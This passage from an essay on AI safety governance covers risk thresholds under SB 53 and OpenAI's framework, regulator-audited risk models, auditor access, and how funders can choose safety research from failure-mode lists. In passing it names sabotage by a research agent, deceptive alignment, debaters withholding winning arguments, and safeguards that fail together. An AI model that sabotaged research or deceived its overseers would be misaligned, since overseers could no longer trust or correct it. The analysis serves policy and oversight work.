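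The Code tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for this modelling but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. One signatory could build a detailed fault tree and another could write a few scenarios, and both could argue that they had complied.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which helps cover models that are never released to the public. But the law does not set a level of risk at which a release becomes illegal, so developers can largely choose their own standard.

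OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures describe only severity, and a complete threshold would also need a probability, as in aviation.

Most entries on a failure-mode list for debate would fall outside these rules. If an assistant caused security breaches that cost its customers a few million dollars, the losses would be well below the $1 billion threshold. Sabotage by a research agent might count as loss of control, but the company would have to trace how a flaw in one experiment could lead to a disaster.

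### Developers model, experts audit, regulators decide

Touzet and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, in which regulators would require developers to build risk models with explicit scenarios and to account for how events depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with thresholds society had set in advance and decide whether to certify the system for deployment.

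The proposal would take the final decision away from the company that profits from a release. It would also let regulators compare companies, provided the companies all measured risk in the same units. OpenAI supports parts of this idea. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs public institutions that test models before deployment and support independent assessments. Elsewhere, OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

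One objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to compare with a fixed threshold. In Murray and colleagues' study, for example, the human experts' and the language model's estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. If a threshold lay between the two, whether the system was legal would depend on which estimate was used. Regulators could require developers to use the pessimistic end of a range, but unless auditors checked the ranges, this would reward developers for reporting narrow ones.

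Auditors also need enough access to find scenarios that the developer left out. If they see only what the developer selects, they can check the calculations but may never learn about a shared judge model or an open network connection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot from November 2026 with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

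Audits would also have to be fast. The Reactor Safety Study took three years, while Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Building a full model for every version would be impractical, so auditors would need to keep a standing model and update only the parts that a new version affects. Deciding which parts to update takes judgement, and AISI's outdated decision about internet access shows how that judgement can go wrong.

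Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers because it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and in return for what benefits. For some dangers, a simpler approach is to ban them outright, as the treaties against chemical and biological weapons do. Jackson and colleagues describe thresholds for intolerable AI risks as drawing on that tradition. An outright ban needs no probability estimate, but it needs a definition clear enough for inspectors to apply.

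Governments can intervene without any of these methods. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. This may have reduced the immediate risk, but case-by-case approval gives other developers little idea of what evidence they would need. As a first step towards the fuller proposal, regulators could sensibly check fixed requirements, such as whether a training network is offline, while researchers work on better estimates.

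### Choosing which research to fund

Failure-mode lists can also help funders, who face much the same question as a developer choosing a second safeguard. Suppose the main safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a funder can pay either to halve that rate to 5% or to develop another technique that fails 40% of the time. If the new technique's failures are independent of the main safeguard's, both would fail together 4% of the time, so the second project is slightly better.

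The second project is the better choice as long as the new technique catches more than half of the cases that the main safeguard misses, whether or not the two are independent. The technique's average success rate matters much less. A funder should therefore ask for early tests on those missed cases, even if the technique looks weak on others.

A catalogue can also show which experiments are worth doing first. Dung and Mai's case for combining debate with representation engineering depends on debate's tick for deceptive alignment, which is doubtful. A funder could fund a small study of whether debaters withhold winning arguments first, and pay for the expensive work of adding debate to ordinary training only if the results are encouraging.

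Research on dangerous generalization could support six of the seven techniques in Dung and Mai's table. Funding it is probably safer than funding one unusual technique, but the problem may be hard because it affects so many techniques. The table does not include the chance of success or the cost, so a funder has to estimate both.

Counting neglected entries is a weaker guide. An empty row may be a matching error, as Arb Research's zero probably was, or researchers may have tried the problem and found no way to make progress. It is worth asking a few specialists which explanation applies before funding work on an empty row.

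Dung and Mai want funders to rely on more mature analyses than their own, with better evidence. They also suggest that such analyses could help decide which AI systems people may develop or deploy, and under what conditions. They argue that development should proceed more cautiously if the available safeguards all tend to fail together. Measurements of joint failure are therefore worth funding even when they don't improve any technique, because a bad result could justify a delay.
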